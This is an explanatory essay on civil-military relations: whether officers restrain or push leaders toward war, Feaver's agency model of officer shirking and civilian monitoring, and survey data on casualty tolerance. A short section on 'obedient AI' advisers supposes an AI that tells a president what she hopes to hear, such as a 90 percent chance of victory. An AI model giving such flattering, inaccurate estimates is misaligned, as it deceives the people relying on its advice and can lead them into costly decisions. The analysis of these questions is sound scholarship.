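# Military and civilian preferences on the use of force, and what obedient AI advisers would change

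## Who decides to use force, and what part do officers play?

Civil-military relations is the branch of political science that studies how a country's armed forces, government and public relate to one another. Scholars in the field have long disputed whether professional officers are more or less willing to use force than the civilians they serve. The best-known answer, which comes mainly from the United States, is that officers there are slower than civilians to start a war but want more force than civilians do once one has begun. The question matters in practice because leaders rarely decide on war alone. They rely on officers to estimate the chances of success, draw up the plans and do the fighting, and an AI system could in principle take over part of that work.

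Most governments practise *civilian control*, meaning that elected or appointed civilians have the final say over the armed forces, including on war. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, a text from the US Air Force's Air University, describes a chain in which the public delegates authority to a government, and the government delegates the use of force to the military. Social scientists call whoever hands over a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. The political scientist Peter Feaver has built a theory of military obedience on these terms, with the civilian leader as principal and the military as agent. In a 2021 article that opens the readings in National Defense University's *Civil-Military Module Discussion Questions*, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn trace the leader's claim to decide to the voters, who choose civilian politicians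 and can remove them. Civilians therefore "have a right to be wrong", because their claim does not rest on better judgement.

A *militarised dispute* is a confrontation in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most statistical studies count these disputes rather than full wars, which are rare. *Initiation* is the decision to threaten or use force first in a dispute, and *escalation* is a decision to raise the level of force after a dispute or war has begun. A government that sends warships to a neighbour's coast has initiated a dispute even if nobody fires. If it later bombs a port there, it has escalated. An officer may well oppose initiation but favour escalation, which a general label such as "hawk" or "dove" does not show.

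### Advising, planning and carrying out

Officers advise the leader on whether to use force, plan the military options, and carry out the order. An invented crisis shows how each role can change the outcome.

Officers can influence every stage of a crisis without openly defying the president. Suppose a neighbour's troops land on a disputed island beside a gas field, and nobody has fired. The president asks her military chief of staff whether the navy could retake the island. He puts the odds at one in two, so she opens talks. If he had said nine in ten, she might have ordered a landing that night. The talks stall, and she asks for options. The staff offers a full invasion or a diplomatic protest, but not the blockade she wants, because the planners think blockades fail. She insists on a blockade and orders the fleet to turn ships back without shooting. The fleet takes two weeks to arrive,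 and by then the neighbour has dug in. Then one captain reads his instructions loosely and fires on a patrol boat.

Real disputes between American leaders and their generals follow a similar pattern. US military chiefs often say that their job is to give "best military advice". Feaver and Kohn report that the phrase can sound like a threat to civilians, because "best" implies that only one choice is sound, and if the president rejects the advice and it leaks, critics can use it against her. Officers also disagree among themselves. When President George W. Bush considered sending more troops to Iraq in 2006, some distinguished officers urged him to do it and others urged him not to. On planning, Feaver and Kohn consider it bad practice for advisers to hide or omit options, since a president is entitled to see a workable version of the course she prefers, if only to learn how hard it would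 be. The two sides also disagree about timing, because civilians put off decisions to keep the president's choices open, while officers want an early and clear decision so that they can prepare. On carrying out orders, the rules are clear about illegal orders but much less clear about those that are legal but "unwise". The same university asks its senior students what they would do if given an unwise order.

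The political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a fairly clean division of labour in which civilians decide whom to fight and when, and officers decide on operations and tactics. His book *The Soldier and the State* (1957) still shapes how American officers see their profession. Feaver and Kohn think that few civilian leaders keep to Huntington's division, and that most draw the line between civilian and military matters themselves and may move it from day to day. The two views conflict over planning, because whoever writes the list of options partly decides whether to fight.

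### Why delegation bears on the causes of war

This might affect how often wars happen, though it is not obvious that it should. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states that act as single, rational deciders ever fight each other. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree on those terms beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed.

Fearon's example is two parties dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B, as shares of what is at stake. A will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B will let A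 have any share below *p* + *b*, so the range of possible deals is *a* + *b* wide. The result requires that the stakes be divisible, or at least open to side payments, and that leaders not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon regards both as mild assumptions.

Rational states then go to war only if something blocks the deal. Fearon finds two such obstacles convincing. Either each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to bluff about it, or one side cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain later. He deliberately leaves out cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, although he believes these cases are very important in practice.

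In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Jackson and Morelli (2007) address the case that Fearon left out. They define a leader's *political bias* as the share of a war's gains that the leader receives, divided by the share of its costs that the leader bears. A leader with a bias of one is unbiased, with gains and costs in the same ratio as the country's. Suppose two countries are equally rich and equally strong, and a war would cost each of them a tenth of its wealth and let the winner seize a fifth of the loser's. Each country can expect to gain 10 percent of its wealth (an even chance of a fifth) and to lose 20 percent (the tenth that war costs, plus an even chance of losing a fifth), so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader with a bias above two wants war, and if both leaders do, no payment from one to the other can prevent it. Jackson and Morelli prove that some payment can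 always prevent war if both leaders are unbiased and treaties hold.

The sources of bias they mention include personal glory, re-election in wartime and, under military rule, the power that a leader accumulates by keeping his troops busy. Bias can also fall below one, as with a leader who expects to lose office after a defeat. A country would not always choose an unbiased leader. In the model, a somewhat warlike leader extracts concessions by bargaining harder, and when the two countries can make payments to each other, at least one of them will want such a leader.

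Jackson and Morelli treat the leader as an agent acting for the country, which is her principal. Generals are one level further down, as agents of the leader. A general under civilian control does not decide whether to go to war, so any bias he has can have an effect only through what he tells the leader, the options he offers her and how he carries out her orders.

False information alone can cause a war, and Fearon's example of dividing $100 shows how large the error must be. If both sides feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Smaller errors can leave room for a bargain. Suppose the true odds are even and the rival knows this, but a general tells his president she has a 70 percent chance of winning. She now values war at $50 and rejects an offer of $40 that she would have accepted on an honest estimate. The rival would still give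 up nearly $70 rather than fight, so a bargain remains possible. If the general says 90 percent, she values war at $70 and no bargain is possible. If he says 30 percent, she would settle for as little as $11. Cautious officers may therefore keep the peace, but their caution can lead their country to accept a worse bargain.

### Do officers restrain leaders or push them?

Scholars have long disagreed about whether officers are more or less willing than civilians to use force. Huntington gave the classic account of *military conservatism*, the thesis that professional officers are more reluctant than civilians to start wars. Kaplan writes in *Looking the World in the Eye* that Huntington thought military leaders had to take for granted the "irrationality, weakness, and evil in human nature". Such an officer sees threats everywhere because he judges other states by what they can do, not by what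 they say they intend. Horowitz and Stam (2012) explain in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* that this fear leads Huntington's officer to ask for more weapons and better preparation, but he still wants war only as a last resort.

Morris Janowitz, a sociologist who wrote about the American officer corps in 1960, reached a similar view. He argued that civilians who know little about the military mistake professional soldiers for militarists, and that officers are often more realistic about force than the civilians above them. Horowitz and Stam list the usual reasons: soldiers are the ones who die, a defeat can end a senior officer's career, and officers tend to think that civilians underestimate the toll of war.

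The rival thesis, *military activism*, is that training and interest incline officers towards force. Its interest-based version goes back to Alexis de Tocqueville, who reasoned in 1835 that officers want promotion, that promotions come when armies grow, and that armies grow in wartime. The economist Joseph Schumpeter added in 1919 that wars justify a professional army's existence and budget. A psychological version, which doesn't depend on self-interest, is that people who have spent their careers learning to use violence come to see it as a solution to political problems and overlook other solutions.

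Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, argues that armed forces make war more likely, but not because they benefit from it. He finds no evidence that they profit from war as organisations, or think they do, and he quotes a tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies". They want size, money, independence and prestige. To get these they must persuade civilians that the country might need force, so they exaggerate the hostility of other states, the ease of conquest and the advantage of striking first. Civilians who believe them may then start a war that the officers never sought. Van Evera also holds that militaries favour offensive plans, which make it dangerous to wait. He thinks they tend to be too pessimistic in peacetime about how a future war would go, but become too optimistic in wartime and favour prolonging wars that are lost or deadlocked.

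By Van Evera's own rough count, officers were somewhat more hawkish than civilians overall. The difference disappears once he removes cases such as Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, where he suspects that the military had come to believe its own propaganda. The remaining cases are mixed. Israeli officers pressed for war in 1967, while Italy's chief of staff advised Mussolini against it in 1940. Removing the propaganda cases makes sense if the question is whether soldiers are warlike by nature. They should stay in if the question is what advice leaders receive, because the source of the officers' enthusiasm makes no difference to a leader who has to take their advice. Van Evera concedes that neither he nor Huntington had surveyed military advice systematically.

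The German army can be used to support opposite views of whether officers favour war, depending on which examples are chosen. Horowitz and Stam support the idea of military conservatism by citing the view that German generals before the First World War regarded war as a last resort. Van Evera says German officers pushed civilian leaders towards war in 1905, 1909, 1912 and 1914.

Officers' caution may also have little to do with being soldiers. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?*, raises the idea that officers have strong incentives to promote force but hold back where civilians can punish them for a failed use of it. If so, their caution would result from civilian control, and evidence from the United States, where that control is strong, would be a poor guide to countries where it is weak. Statistical comparisons across countries have not settled the matter.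 *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) begins by noting that their findings are mixed.

### Obedient AI in the officer's place

*Obedient AI* means an idealized AI system that does what its principal intends, has no aims of its own and does not refuse, leak or resign. It would have no career or budget to protect and would not fear for comrades. A leader who replaced her officers with it would remove a restraint on starting wars if military conservatism is right, or a source of pressure to start them if military activism is right.

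The effect of AI depends on which of the three roles it takes over. If AI advises the president but humans remain in command, commanders may still delay her by sailing the fleet slowly. If AI carries out the orders and officers only advise, she will hear their objections, but they can no longer delay her. If AI does the planning, the blockade she wanted would be on the list of options from the start, along with every other operation she asked about, including some that human planners would have kept from her.

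An obedient adviser may still lack *candour*, the readiness to report unwelcome estimates. An AI could follow every instruction and still tell a president what she hopes to hear, such as that her chance of winning is 90 percent. Human advisers do this too, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon discusses, partly blamed overconfidence before wars on leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Even a candid AI would act on the leader's intentions, not the country's. A leader who stands to gain from a war while others bear the harm would still be biased towards it, and would no longer need to persuade generals who disagreed.

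## Why do officers obey, and when do they resist?

Feaver holds that officers obey because they expect civilians to catch and punish them if they don't. He set out this *agency model* in a 1998 article and developed it in his book *Armed Servants* (2003). It borrows from economic models of employment, in which an employer cannot watch a worker all the time. The military is *working* when it does what the civilian leader would want if she were fully informed, and *shirking* when it does anything else, so even a general who works hard for a policy the president has rejected is shirking.

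The definition of shirking is broad. Swain (2014), in *About Face*, notes that Feaver's 1998 version covers incompetence and insolence, as well as carrying out orders in a way that weakens civilians' power over later decisions. *Agency Theory*, an essay on whether the model suits Africa's young democracies, gives the fuller account from the book. Civilians want the military to protect them from enemies, and they also want to stay in charge. A general who wins the war the president ordered has therefore still shirked if he made the key decisions himself or left the president less able to overrule him next time.

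Officers care a good deal about which wars they fight and how, whereas an ordinary employee may not care what his firm sells. Feaver assumes officers want policies that do not risk their lives needlessly and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle. He also assumes they want to act honourably and to face as little civilian interference as possible.

### Monitoring, detection and punishment

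The civilian moves first, by choosing how closely to monitor officers. Under *intrusive monitoring*, she might write the rules of engagement herself, order audits and regular reports, or take back a task she had delegated. She can also monitor more loosely, promoting officers she trusts, promising them more freedom if they behave, and relying on journalists, think tanks and rival services to report problems. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003) explains that the more burdensome close monitoring is, the less of it she will do.

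The military then works or shirks. The further an officer's preferences are from the president's, the more he has to gain from shirking. He weighs that gain against the chance that she will find out and punish him. Close monitoring makes her more likely to find out.

If she does, she has to decide whether to punish him. Economists who model employment usually take punishment for granted, but Feaver does not, because a president may be too weak politically to punish a popular general. She can cut the military's budget, force an officer to retire (sometimes at a lower rank, which reduces his pension), court-martial him, rebuke him in public or stop seeing him. She can also monitor him more closely, which officers dislike enough that it also counts as a punishment.

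Feaver uses the model to explain two periods of American history. During the Cold War civilians and officers disagreed widely, yet the military mostly worked as civilians wished, because close monitoring was fairly easy and officers thought punishment likely. In the 1990s civilians also monitored closely, but the military shirked. Disagreements had grown, and a 1986 law had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the body of service heads that advises the president. The post had gone to Colin Powell, a popular general with political skill. President Bill Clinton had uneasy relations with the armed forces, and officers did not expect him to punish them.

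Owens summarises this argument with approval and reports Feaver's view that civilians monitored the military intrusively in the Clinton years, but then writes that there was "practically no civilian oversight". The difference affects what Donald Rumsfeld needed to do when he took over the Pentagon in 2001. Closer monitoring would have been enough if nobody had been watching in the 1990s, but it would have achieved little if civilians had been watching and officers did not fear them.

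### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an officer would gain 3 from shirking and lose 10 if the president punished him. His expected penalty is 10 multiplied by the chance of detection and by the chance that punishment follows detection. He shirks if his gain exceeds this penalty.

| Gain from shirking | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Expected penalty | What the officer does | Similar case |
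|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Shirks | A distracted president facing a hostile general |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | Works | Feaver's Cold War |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Shirks | Feaver's 1990s |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Works | Huntington's professional officer, trusted and left alone |

If the president punishes half the shirking she detects, the officer works as long as the chance of detection is above 0.6. If she punishes only a fifth of it, no amount of monitoring is enough, because even certain detection brings an expected penalty of 2, less than the officer gains by shirking. She would then have to make her threats more believable or bring the officer's views closer to her own. An obedient AI would work at any level of monitoring because it would have nothing to gain from shirking.

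The president must also decide whether to monitor officers closely. Suppose she loses 4 if an officer shirks and loses 1 by monitoring closely, which raises the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.8. If she punishes half the offenders she catches, close monitoring is worthwhile because it makes an officer who would have shirked work instead. But if the officer gains only 1 from shirking, he would work anyway, so she loses 1 for no benefit.

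Monitoring also seems wasted when the president rarely punishes officers. This makes Feaver's account of the 1990s puzzling at first, because civilians monitored officers even though it did not deter them. Part of Feaver's explanation is that civilians thought monitoring had become less burdensome after the Cold War. Monitoring can also be worthwhile without deterring anyone, if the president learns of a slow deployment in time to repeat the order.

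The model's weak point is that it relies on officers' expectation of punishment, which nobody can observe directly. Feaver infers it from circumstances, such as Truman's firing of MacArthur or Clinton's poor standing with the military. These inferences are reasonable, but he makes them after the fact. A scholar who already knows that officers obeyed in one decade and resisted in another can usually find a reason why they feared punishment more in the first. A stricter test would measure what officers expected before anyone knew how they would behave.

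### Forms of shirking that bear on war

**Inflated estimates.** *Agency Theory* compares the general to a car mechanic, who knows more than his customer and gains if she buys the bigger repair. An officer who wants to avoid a mission can overstate the threat, the troops needed or the likely casualties. If the president is willing to send 20,000 troops, an estimate of 200,000 works as a veto. An officer who accepts the mission but wants overwhelming force for it can inflate his estimates too. Closer supervision of operations may make this worse. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver 2006) argues that as new technology lets presidents watch operations more closely, officers will bargain harder beforehand over how much the president commits to a crisis.

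**Narrow option sets.** Planners may replace the option a president wants with one they prefer. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (Wood, 2026) recounts how civilians directed the US Air Force to plan a bombing campaign that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe. The Air Force instead planned to bomb targets inside the Soviet Union, which it preferred. Rivalry between the services can widen the president's options again. When the Joint Chiefs recommended sending another 90,000 servicemen to Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wanted a smaller commitment for electoral reasons. The head of the Marine Corps broke with the other chiefs and offered a plan that needed only 5,000 Marines. Johnson accepted it because it suited his politics, which is no evidence that 5,000 Marines could do the job.

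A commander can obey an order so slowly that the opportunity passes, as the fleet did in the invented island crisis. Owens counts this foot-dragging as shirking and expected more of it under Rumsfeld.

An officer who cannot persuade the president in private can leak his objections to a newspaper, which makes them politically riskier to ignore. Owens describes a surge of leaks against Rumsfeld before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and press attacks on him in the first week of the war, when the advance slowed.

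**Appeals to Congress.** American officers answer to Congress as well as to the president. The Senate confirms the service chiefs, who have a legal right to speak before congressional committees. Wood points out that they can use these appearances to reveal facts that embarrass the president or a rival service. The political scientist Deborah Avant revised Feaver's model to account for officers answering to both Congress and the president. When the two disagree, most scholars expect the military to play one off against the other and gain freedom of action.

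Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, found that this often fails. From 2013 the Air Force tried to retire the A-10, an ageing ground-attack aircraft, to save $4.2 billion. President Barack Obama supported the plan, but members of Congress with A-10 bases in their states and districts wrote a ban into law and kept renewing it. The Air Force lost despite the president's support because Congress alone controls the money. It also failed to prevent the creation of a separate Space Force, but the 2019 law was vague enough to let the Air Force build the new service largely as it liked. Neither dispute was about going to war, where the president has far more power to act alone. Still, they suggest that a general who takes his objections to Congress needs members willing to use their own powers, such as control over funding.

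Civilians can catch some of these forms of resistance far more easily than others. Anyone with a map can see that a fleet is late, and a leak is public even if the leaker stays anonymous. An estimate is harder to check, and Wood gives several reasons. The work is mental, so nobody can tell by looking at a war plan how much honest effort went into it. Wars are too rare to test many plans, and most civilian leaders lack the experience to judge them. The armed forces play hundreds of wargames a year, and a report on one can run to hundreds of pages that senior officials never read. The Joint Chiefs have also refused to show the defence secretary the logs of their deliberations.

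Comparison helps, but the services do such different work that a president rarely has anything to compare. Franklin Roosevelt was an exception because he saw American plans next to British ones in the Second World War. He came to prefer the British plans because far more staff work had gone into them. Wood argues that until then Roosevelt had not noticed how little effort his own chiefs were putting in.

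An organisation's size makes it even harder to tell who is at fault. Wood uses a calculation by the economist Gordon Tullock. If an organisation has ten levels and people at each level carry out 90 percent of what they are told, only about 35 percent of the leader's wishes are carried out at the bottom (0.9 to the tenth power). A president who sees a poor result cannot easily tell whether the army chief resisted her orders or his subordinates failed to carry them out. Tullock's broader point holds, but his figure probably exaggerates the loss in an army that checks whether units have followed orders, because it assumes that every level loses another tenth and that nobody corrects the errors.

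Feaver's reasoning implies that an officer who wants to stop a war should give the president a pessimistic estimate of how it would go, because if the president believes it and calls off the attack, no battle will show whether the officer was wrong.

### When civilians punish

The most famous punishment in American civil-military relations was the dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, who openly opposed President Harry Truman. MacArthur commanded the American-led forces in the Korean War. After China entered the war in late 1950, he wanted to carry the fighting into China, while Truman wanted to confine it to Korea. Swain writes that MacArthur thought political considerations had weakened Truman's will to win, and that nearly all the main army field commanders also resented Truman's aims. MacArthur made his case in public and in a letter to the Republican leader in the House of Representatives,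 who read it aloud there in April 1951. Truman dismissed him within days.

Feaver thinks Truman's dismissal of MacArthur kept officers obedient for decades. An unpopular president had fired a national hero, so no officer could count on his reputation to protect him. In terms of the worked example, Truman raised the chance of punishment that later generals expected.

Forty years later, in late 1992 and early 1993, Powell led the resistance to Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces, and the plan failed. Powell had also argued in public against intervening in Bosnia, but he kept his job.

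Bessner and Lorber's *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (2012) compares MacArthur's defiance of Truman with Powell's defeat of Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, to explain when civilians punish officers. It links punishment to how much the issue matters and whether the civilian has support within the military for punishing the offender. Truman was protecting his control of a war that could have spread to China, and the Joint Chiefs agreed that MacArthur should go. Clinton was opposed by Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and by many other officers.

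Bessner and Lorber's two cases are enough to suggest their theory but too few to test it, especially since the theory came from those same cases. They chose them because the insubordination was beyond doubt. That makes the comparison clean but leaves out quieter kinds of shirking, in which a president must first decide whether an officer has done anything wrong. For example, if MacArthur had only told Truman that a limited war would kill twice as many people, Truman would have had little to punish him for.

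Wood adds that presidents hesitate partly because a president who quarrels with the Joint Chiefs uses up political capital she may need elsewhere. Tullock divided subordinates into courtiers, who owe everything to their master, and barons, who have wealth, charisma or expertise of their own. The Joint Chiefs are closer to barons, even though the president appoints them, because they have decades of specialised knowledge and the public generally thinks well of the military.

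### Is honest dissent shirking?

An officer who tells the president that her war will fail is doing his job, and Feaver does not count this as shirking. He wants officers to advise against foolish wars, strenuously if necessary, and then to carry out the order faithfully if the president goes ahead. Dissent becomes shirking when the officer misleads her, hides options or keeps resisting the decision after she has made it.

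Honest advice is distinct from sabotage in principle, but telling them apart requires knowing what the officer believes. If one general expects 2,000 deaths but reports 10,000 to stop the war, and another sincerely expects 10,000, the president hears the same number from both. Unless she can find out what each general believes, any punishment that deters the liar will also deter the honest pessimist. If the pessimist sees a one in five chance that she will take him for a saboteur, and would lose 10 units if she did, his expected penalty for telling the truth is 2 units. He may well report 5,000 deaths instead of the 10,000 he expects.

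Brookings' *Failed Expectations* criticises civilian officials for expecting obedience to the full range of their wishes, "however frivolous, ill-conceived, or self-serving". Owens thought Rumsfeld was right to assert control, but warned in 2003 that officers believed Rumsfeld wanted yes-men and would not tolerate dissent, which Owens called "a recipe for disaster". He wanted Rumsfeld to challenge his generals constantly and encourage them to argue back. That would help when an officer has reasons to give, because a sincere estimate should stand up to questioning better than an invented one, although a clever officer can prepare for the questions.

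Feaver defines "working" as doing what the president would want if she were fully informed, and she cannot be fully informed if her officers are afraid to tell her things. Punishing officers more often may therefore make them carry out her orders more faithfully but give her worse advice.

### Do officers need threats at all?

Huntington explained obedience as part of a bargain. Civilians leave military matters to a professional officer corps, which in return "stands ready to carry out the wishes" of whichever civilians legitimately hold power. He called this *objective control*.

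*Agency Theory* raises the charge that Huntington's explanation of civilian control is circular. He explains civilian control by professionalism, but he defines professionalism partly as willing submission to civilian control. If an army disobeys, he can always say that it was not professional. The essay also suggests that the argument is no longer circular if officers obey because civilians reward them with freedom in their own field. Huntington would then be describing a bargain between two parties, much like Feaver's theory, in which autonomy is one of the rewards civilians can offer.

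Feaver argues against Huntington that American civilians broke their side of the bargain by interfering in military affairs throughout the Cold War, and that the military obeyed them anyway. Huntington had also written in 1957 that the United States could not be secure unless its society became more conservative. Feaver replies that the country became more liberal and won the Cold War. This history is strong evidence against Huntington's prescription, but weaker evidence that officers obeyed out of fear, because they may have obeyed out of duty even when civilians meddled.

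Feaver does leave room for duty by treating honour as something officers want, so a strong sense of it lowers what they gain by shirking. In the worked example, an officer who would gain 3 from shirking but lose 2 in self-respect has a net gain of only 1, and he works even when the president barely watches him. Including honour makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, because a defender can attribute obedience by unwatched officers to honour and resistance by watched officers to weak punishment. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how much officers valued obedience before seeing what they did.

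Punishment also depends on duty. Because soldiers have the guns, a president can dismiss a general only if the general agrees to leave and other officers allow the dismissal. Feaver concedes that the power to punish rests on "the willingness of the military to be punished". Bessner and Lorber likewise find that civilians need military support to punish. Threats may explain why one American general behaves better than another, but officers must also hold something closer to Huntington's professional ethic for those threats to work.

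Feaver and Kohn (2021) write in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that senior officers accept civilian control but have given little thought to how it works. Their acceptance sounds more like habit or upbringing than calculation, though people can respond to incentives without thinking about how those incentives work.

*Principled Agents* builds on Feaver's model but offers a different account. Officers are loyal to their own service, and each of the four US services in the study has a distinct culture. When a policy is ambiguous, officers interpret it in light of that culture. An air force officer might read an order to "weaken the enemy" as a call to bomb factories, and an army officer might read it as a call to take ground, though neither intends to resist.

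Harnly uses Jeffrey Donnithorne's revision of Feaver's model, which separates the period when officers advise from the period when they carry out the decision. Their freedom in carrying it out depends on whether the policy is specific, immediate, lasting and enforceable. Officers know this while still advising, so a service that expects to lose the argument has good reason to press for vague wording.

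The Air Force's plan to bomb the Soviet Union can fit either explanation. Wood sees a service pursuing its own interests, but its planners may have sincerely believed that strategic bombing was the best way to stop an invasion. The president should have threatened them if they were pursuing their interests, but if they were sincere, the president needed to write a more precise order and check early how they had understood it. Harnly also found that the Air Force sometimes did not want more freedom, which weakens Feaver's assumption that officers always do.

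### The right to be wrong

Feaver thinks officers should obey even an unwise order, because the civilians' "right to be wrong" comes from the voters. An officer who quietly sabotages a foolish war may save lives, but he also takes over a decision that voters gave to somebody else and makes it easier for the next officer, who may have worse judgement, to do the same. Feaver concludes that the country "would be better served even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking".

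The argument establishes who should decide, but it less clearly settles what an officer owes once the president has decided badly. The president's right to order a lawful but disastrous attack does not obviously oblige a particular general to lead it. The general could resign, which would leave the president's decision in place and let her appoint someone else.

*The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) describes a dispute over whether officers are ever right to resign in protest. Donald Snider, James Dubik and James Burk argue that resignation might be right in a limited set of cases. The political scientist Jim Golby replies that such cases may exist in theory but not in practice, because he cannot find a plausible real one that meets the conditions Snider and Dubik set. He also thinks the debate starts too late, because how officers advise before a decision matters more.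 In his view, good advice requires civilians to trust officers, and presidents would trust them less if they publicly treated resignation as a virtue.

Golby's point about trust is persuasive against threats to resign. A general who says he will quit unless he gets his way is bargaining with the president, and she may respond by consulting only officers who would never do that. The point is weaker against a general who gives his honest advice, loses the argument and leaves quietly because he cannot in conscience send his troops to die for the plan. His departure may still embarrass her, but he has not deceived or obstructed her.

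Soldiers may die carrying out a mistaken order, while the president who gave it risks losing an election. Feaver accepts that an officer's willingness to die gives him a moral standing of his own and strengthens his position if he resists, but does not think it entitles him to disobey.

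## Do officers and civilians hold different views on when to fight?

American officers and civilian leaders disagree more about which missions justify war than about using force in general. The main evidence is a survey that the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a group of scholars at three North Carolina universities, ran between September 1998 and June 1999. Before the survey, in 1997, defence secretary William Cohen had said publicly that he worried the armed forces and American society were growing apart. The survey covered about 4,900 people, including 2,901 active-duty officers and cadets according to *Twice the Citizen*, a later article based on the same data.

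The political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi used the survey to compare three groups. The military elite were 623 officers whom the services had selected as promising and sent on advanced courses for their rank. The civilian elite were 683 people who had never served. The institute found them in *Who's Who in America* and similar directories, among foreign policy opinion leaders, and among civilians studying at military colleges. A representative sample of 1,001 adults represented the public.

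Leaving veterans out of the civilian elite gives a cleaner comparison, but real cabinets contain veterans, so the gap between a president's generals and her civilian advisers may be smaller than the survey suggests. Including civilians at military colleges may instead make the survey understate the gap, since people who study beside officers could come to think like them.

### Which missions deserve a war

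In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Feaver and Gelpi argue that the quarrels between reluctant generals and hawkish civilians over Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq were typical of American history. Their survey supports part of this. According to a review for the Independent Institute by Andrew Bacevich of Boston University, it found that civilians without military experience were more willing than soldiers to use force, and that the gap was widest where no vital American interest was at stake.

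According to *Choosing Your Battles*, elite civilians were also more willing to add human rights missions to American foreign policy goals, while elite officers preferred the traditional Cold War agenda. An officer with these views might support defending an ally against invasion but oppose sending troops to stop a massacre in a country of no strategic importance.

Civilians who had never served were also more willing to use force in small steps, while officers preferred to use it decisively, as in the doctrine named after Colin Powell. If a president proposes a few air strikes to push two sides in a civil war towards talks, her generals may therefore object to both the mission and its small scale.

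Veterans in civilian life answered much as serving officers did. Feaver and Gelpi likened elite veterans to Colin Powell and other elite civilians to Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state who pressed for military action in the Balkans. They expected the United States to intervene more often as veterans became rarer in government. That prediction is about what governments do, so it can be tested only against the historical record of disputes.

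### How many deaths each group would accept

The survey's best-known question listed American deaths in earlier operations, from 43 in Somalia to about 400,000 in the Second World War. It then asked respondents to imagine that a president had sent troops on each of three missions and to give the highest number of American military deaths they would accept to achieve each goal. The average answers were as follows:

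| Mission | Elite officers | Elite civilians | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

The numbers of deaths that officers and elite civilians would accept over Taiwan differed by less than 1 percent. Officers would accept about a third as many deaths as elite civilians over Iraq's weapons and about three-fifths as many in Congo. Feaver and Gelpi described the officers' figures for these two missions as a quarter to a half of the civilians', which doesn't quite match their published averages. The officers' caution seems to depend on the mission, since a general aversion to losing soldiers would have lowered their figure for Taiwan too.

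The public would accept more deaths than officers or elite civilians would on all three missions. For Congo, the public's average was 14 times that of elite civilians and 24 times that of officers, so those two groups were much closer to each other than either was to the public. Whether there is a large "civil-military gap" therefore depends on which civilians are compared with officers, and the civilians who decide on war are the elite.

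A few very large answers can raise the public's averages a long way. WRAL's *Duke Professor*, a news report from the time of the Iraq War, cites research by Gelpi in which most Americans would tolerate 500 casualties to keep such weapons from Iraq. That is compatible with an average of nearly 30,000 deaths. If 90 people out of 100 answer 500 and the other ten answer 294,000, the average is 29,850. An answer that large seems less absurd when the question has just mentioned 400,000 deaths. The median answer in each group would be a better guide than the average to what a typical officer or civilian thinks.

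The distinction mattered outside universities. By April 2002, a year before the United States invaded Iraq, a senior Bush administration official was citing the survey approvingly to a journalist, who reported it as showing that the public would tolerate 30,000 deaths.

### Do leaders misjudge the public?

Military and civilian elites overwhelmingly agreed that the American public would rarely tolerate large numbers of casualties. Feaver and Gelpi call this a myth. They argue that the public is "defeat phobic, not casualty phobic", meaning that people turn against a war when they stop believing their side will win.

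Feaver and Gelpi's hardest case is Somalia, where 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993 and President Clinton then withdrew. Feaver, who was on the White House's National Security Council staff at the time, recalls that the staff knew within a day of the first television pictures that the administration no longer had the will to continue the mission. The usual account is that the deaths destroyed public support. Polls put support at 43 percent in September and 36 percent after the battle, and Feaver and Gelpi stress that it had been falling for months. Bacevich answers that American soldiers had been dying for months too, which may be why it fell. The polls do rule out the claim that the mission lost its majority support because of the battle, since support was already below half in September.

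Bacevich also thinks the book's data show that casualty aversion is real. Feaver and Gelpi divide the public into committed hawks, committed doves and two groups between them. As much as 20 percent will back a war only while almost no lives are lost, and another 15 to 40 percent will back it until they stop expecting victory. Neither the hawks nor the doves are a majority, so a president who wants lasting support has to keep both middle groups. On this reading, deaths do reduce her support, but deaths alone drive away fewer people than her advisers fear.

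In June 2004, when fewer than a thousand Americans had died in Iraq, a poll found that seven in ten people considered the level of casualties unacceptable. The survey of 1998–99 had suggested a tolerance about thirty times as high. Part of the explanation is that the survey asked about deaths that would achieve the goal, and by 2004 American searchers had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005), in *Success Matters*, reanalysed published polls and ran a series of their own during the war. They found that tolerance of deaths depends on whether people think the war is right and whether they think it will succeed. Each belief affects how much the other matters, but expected success matters most.

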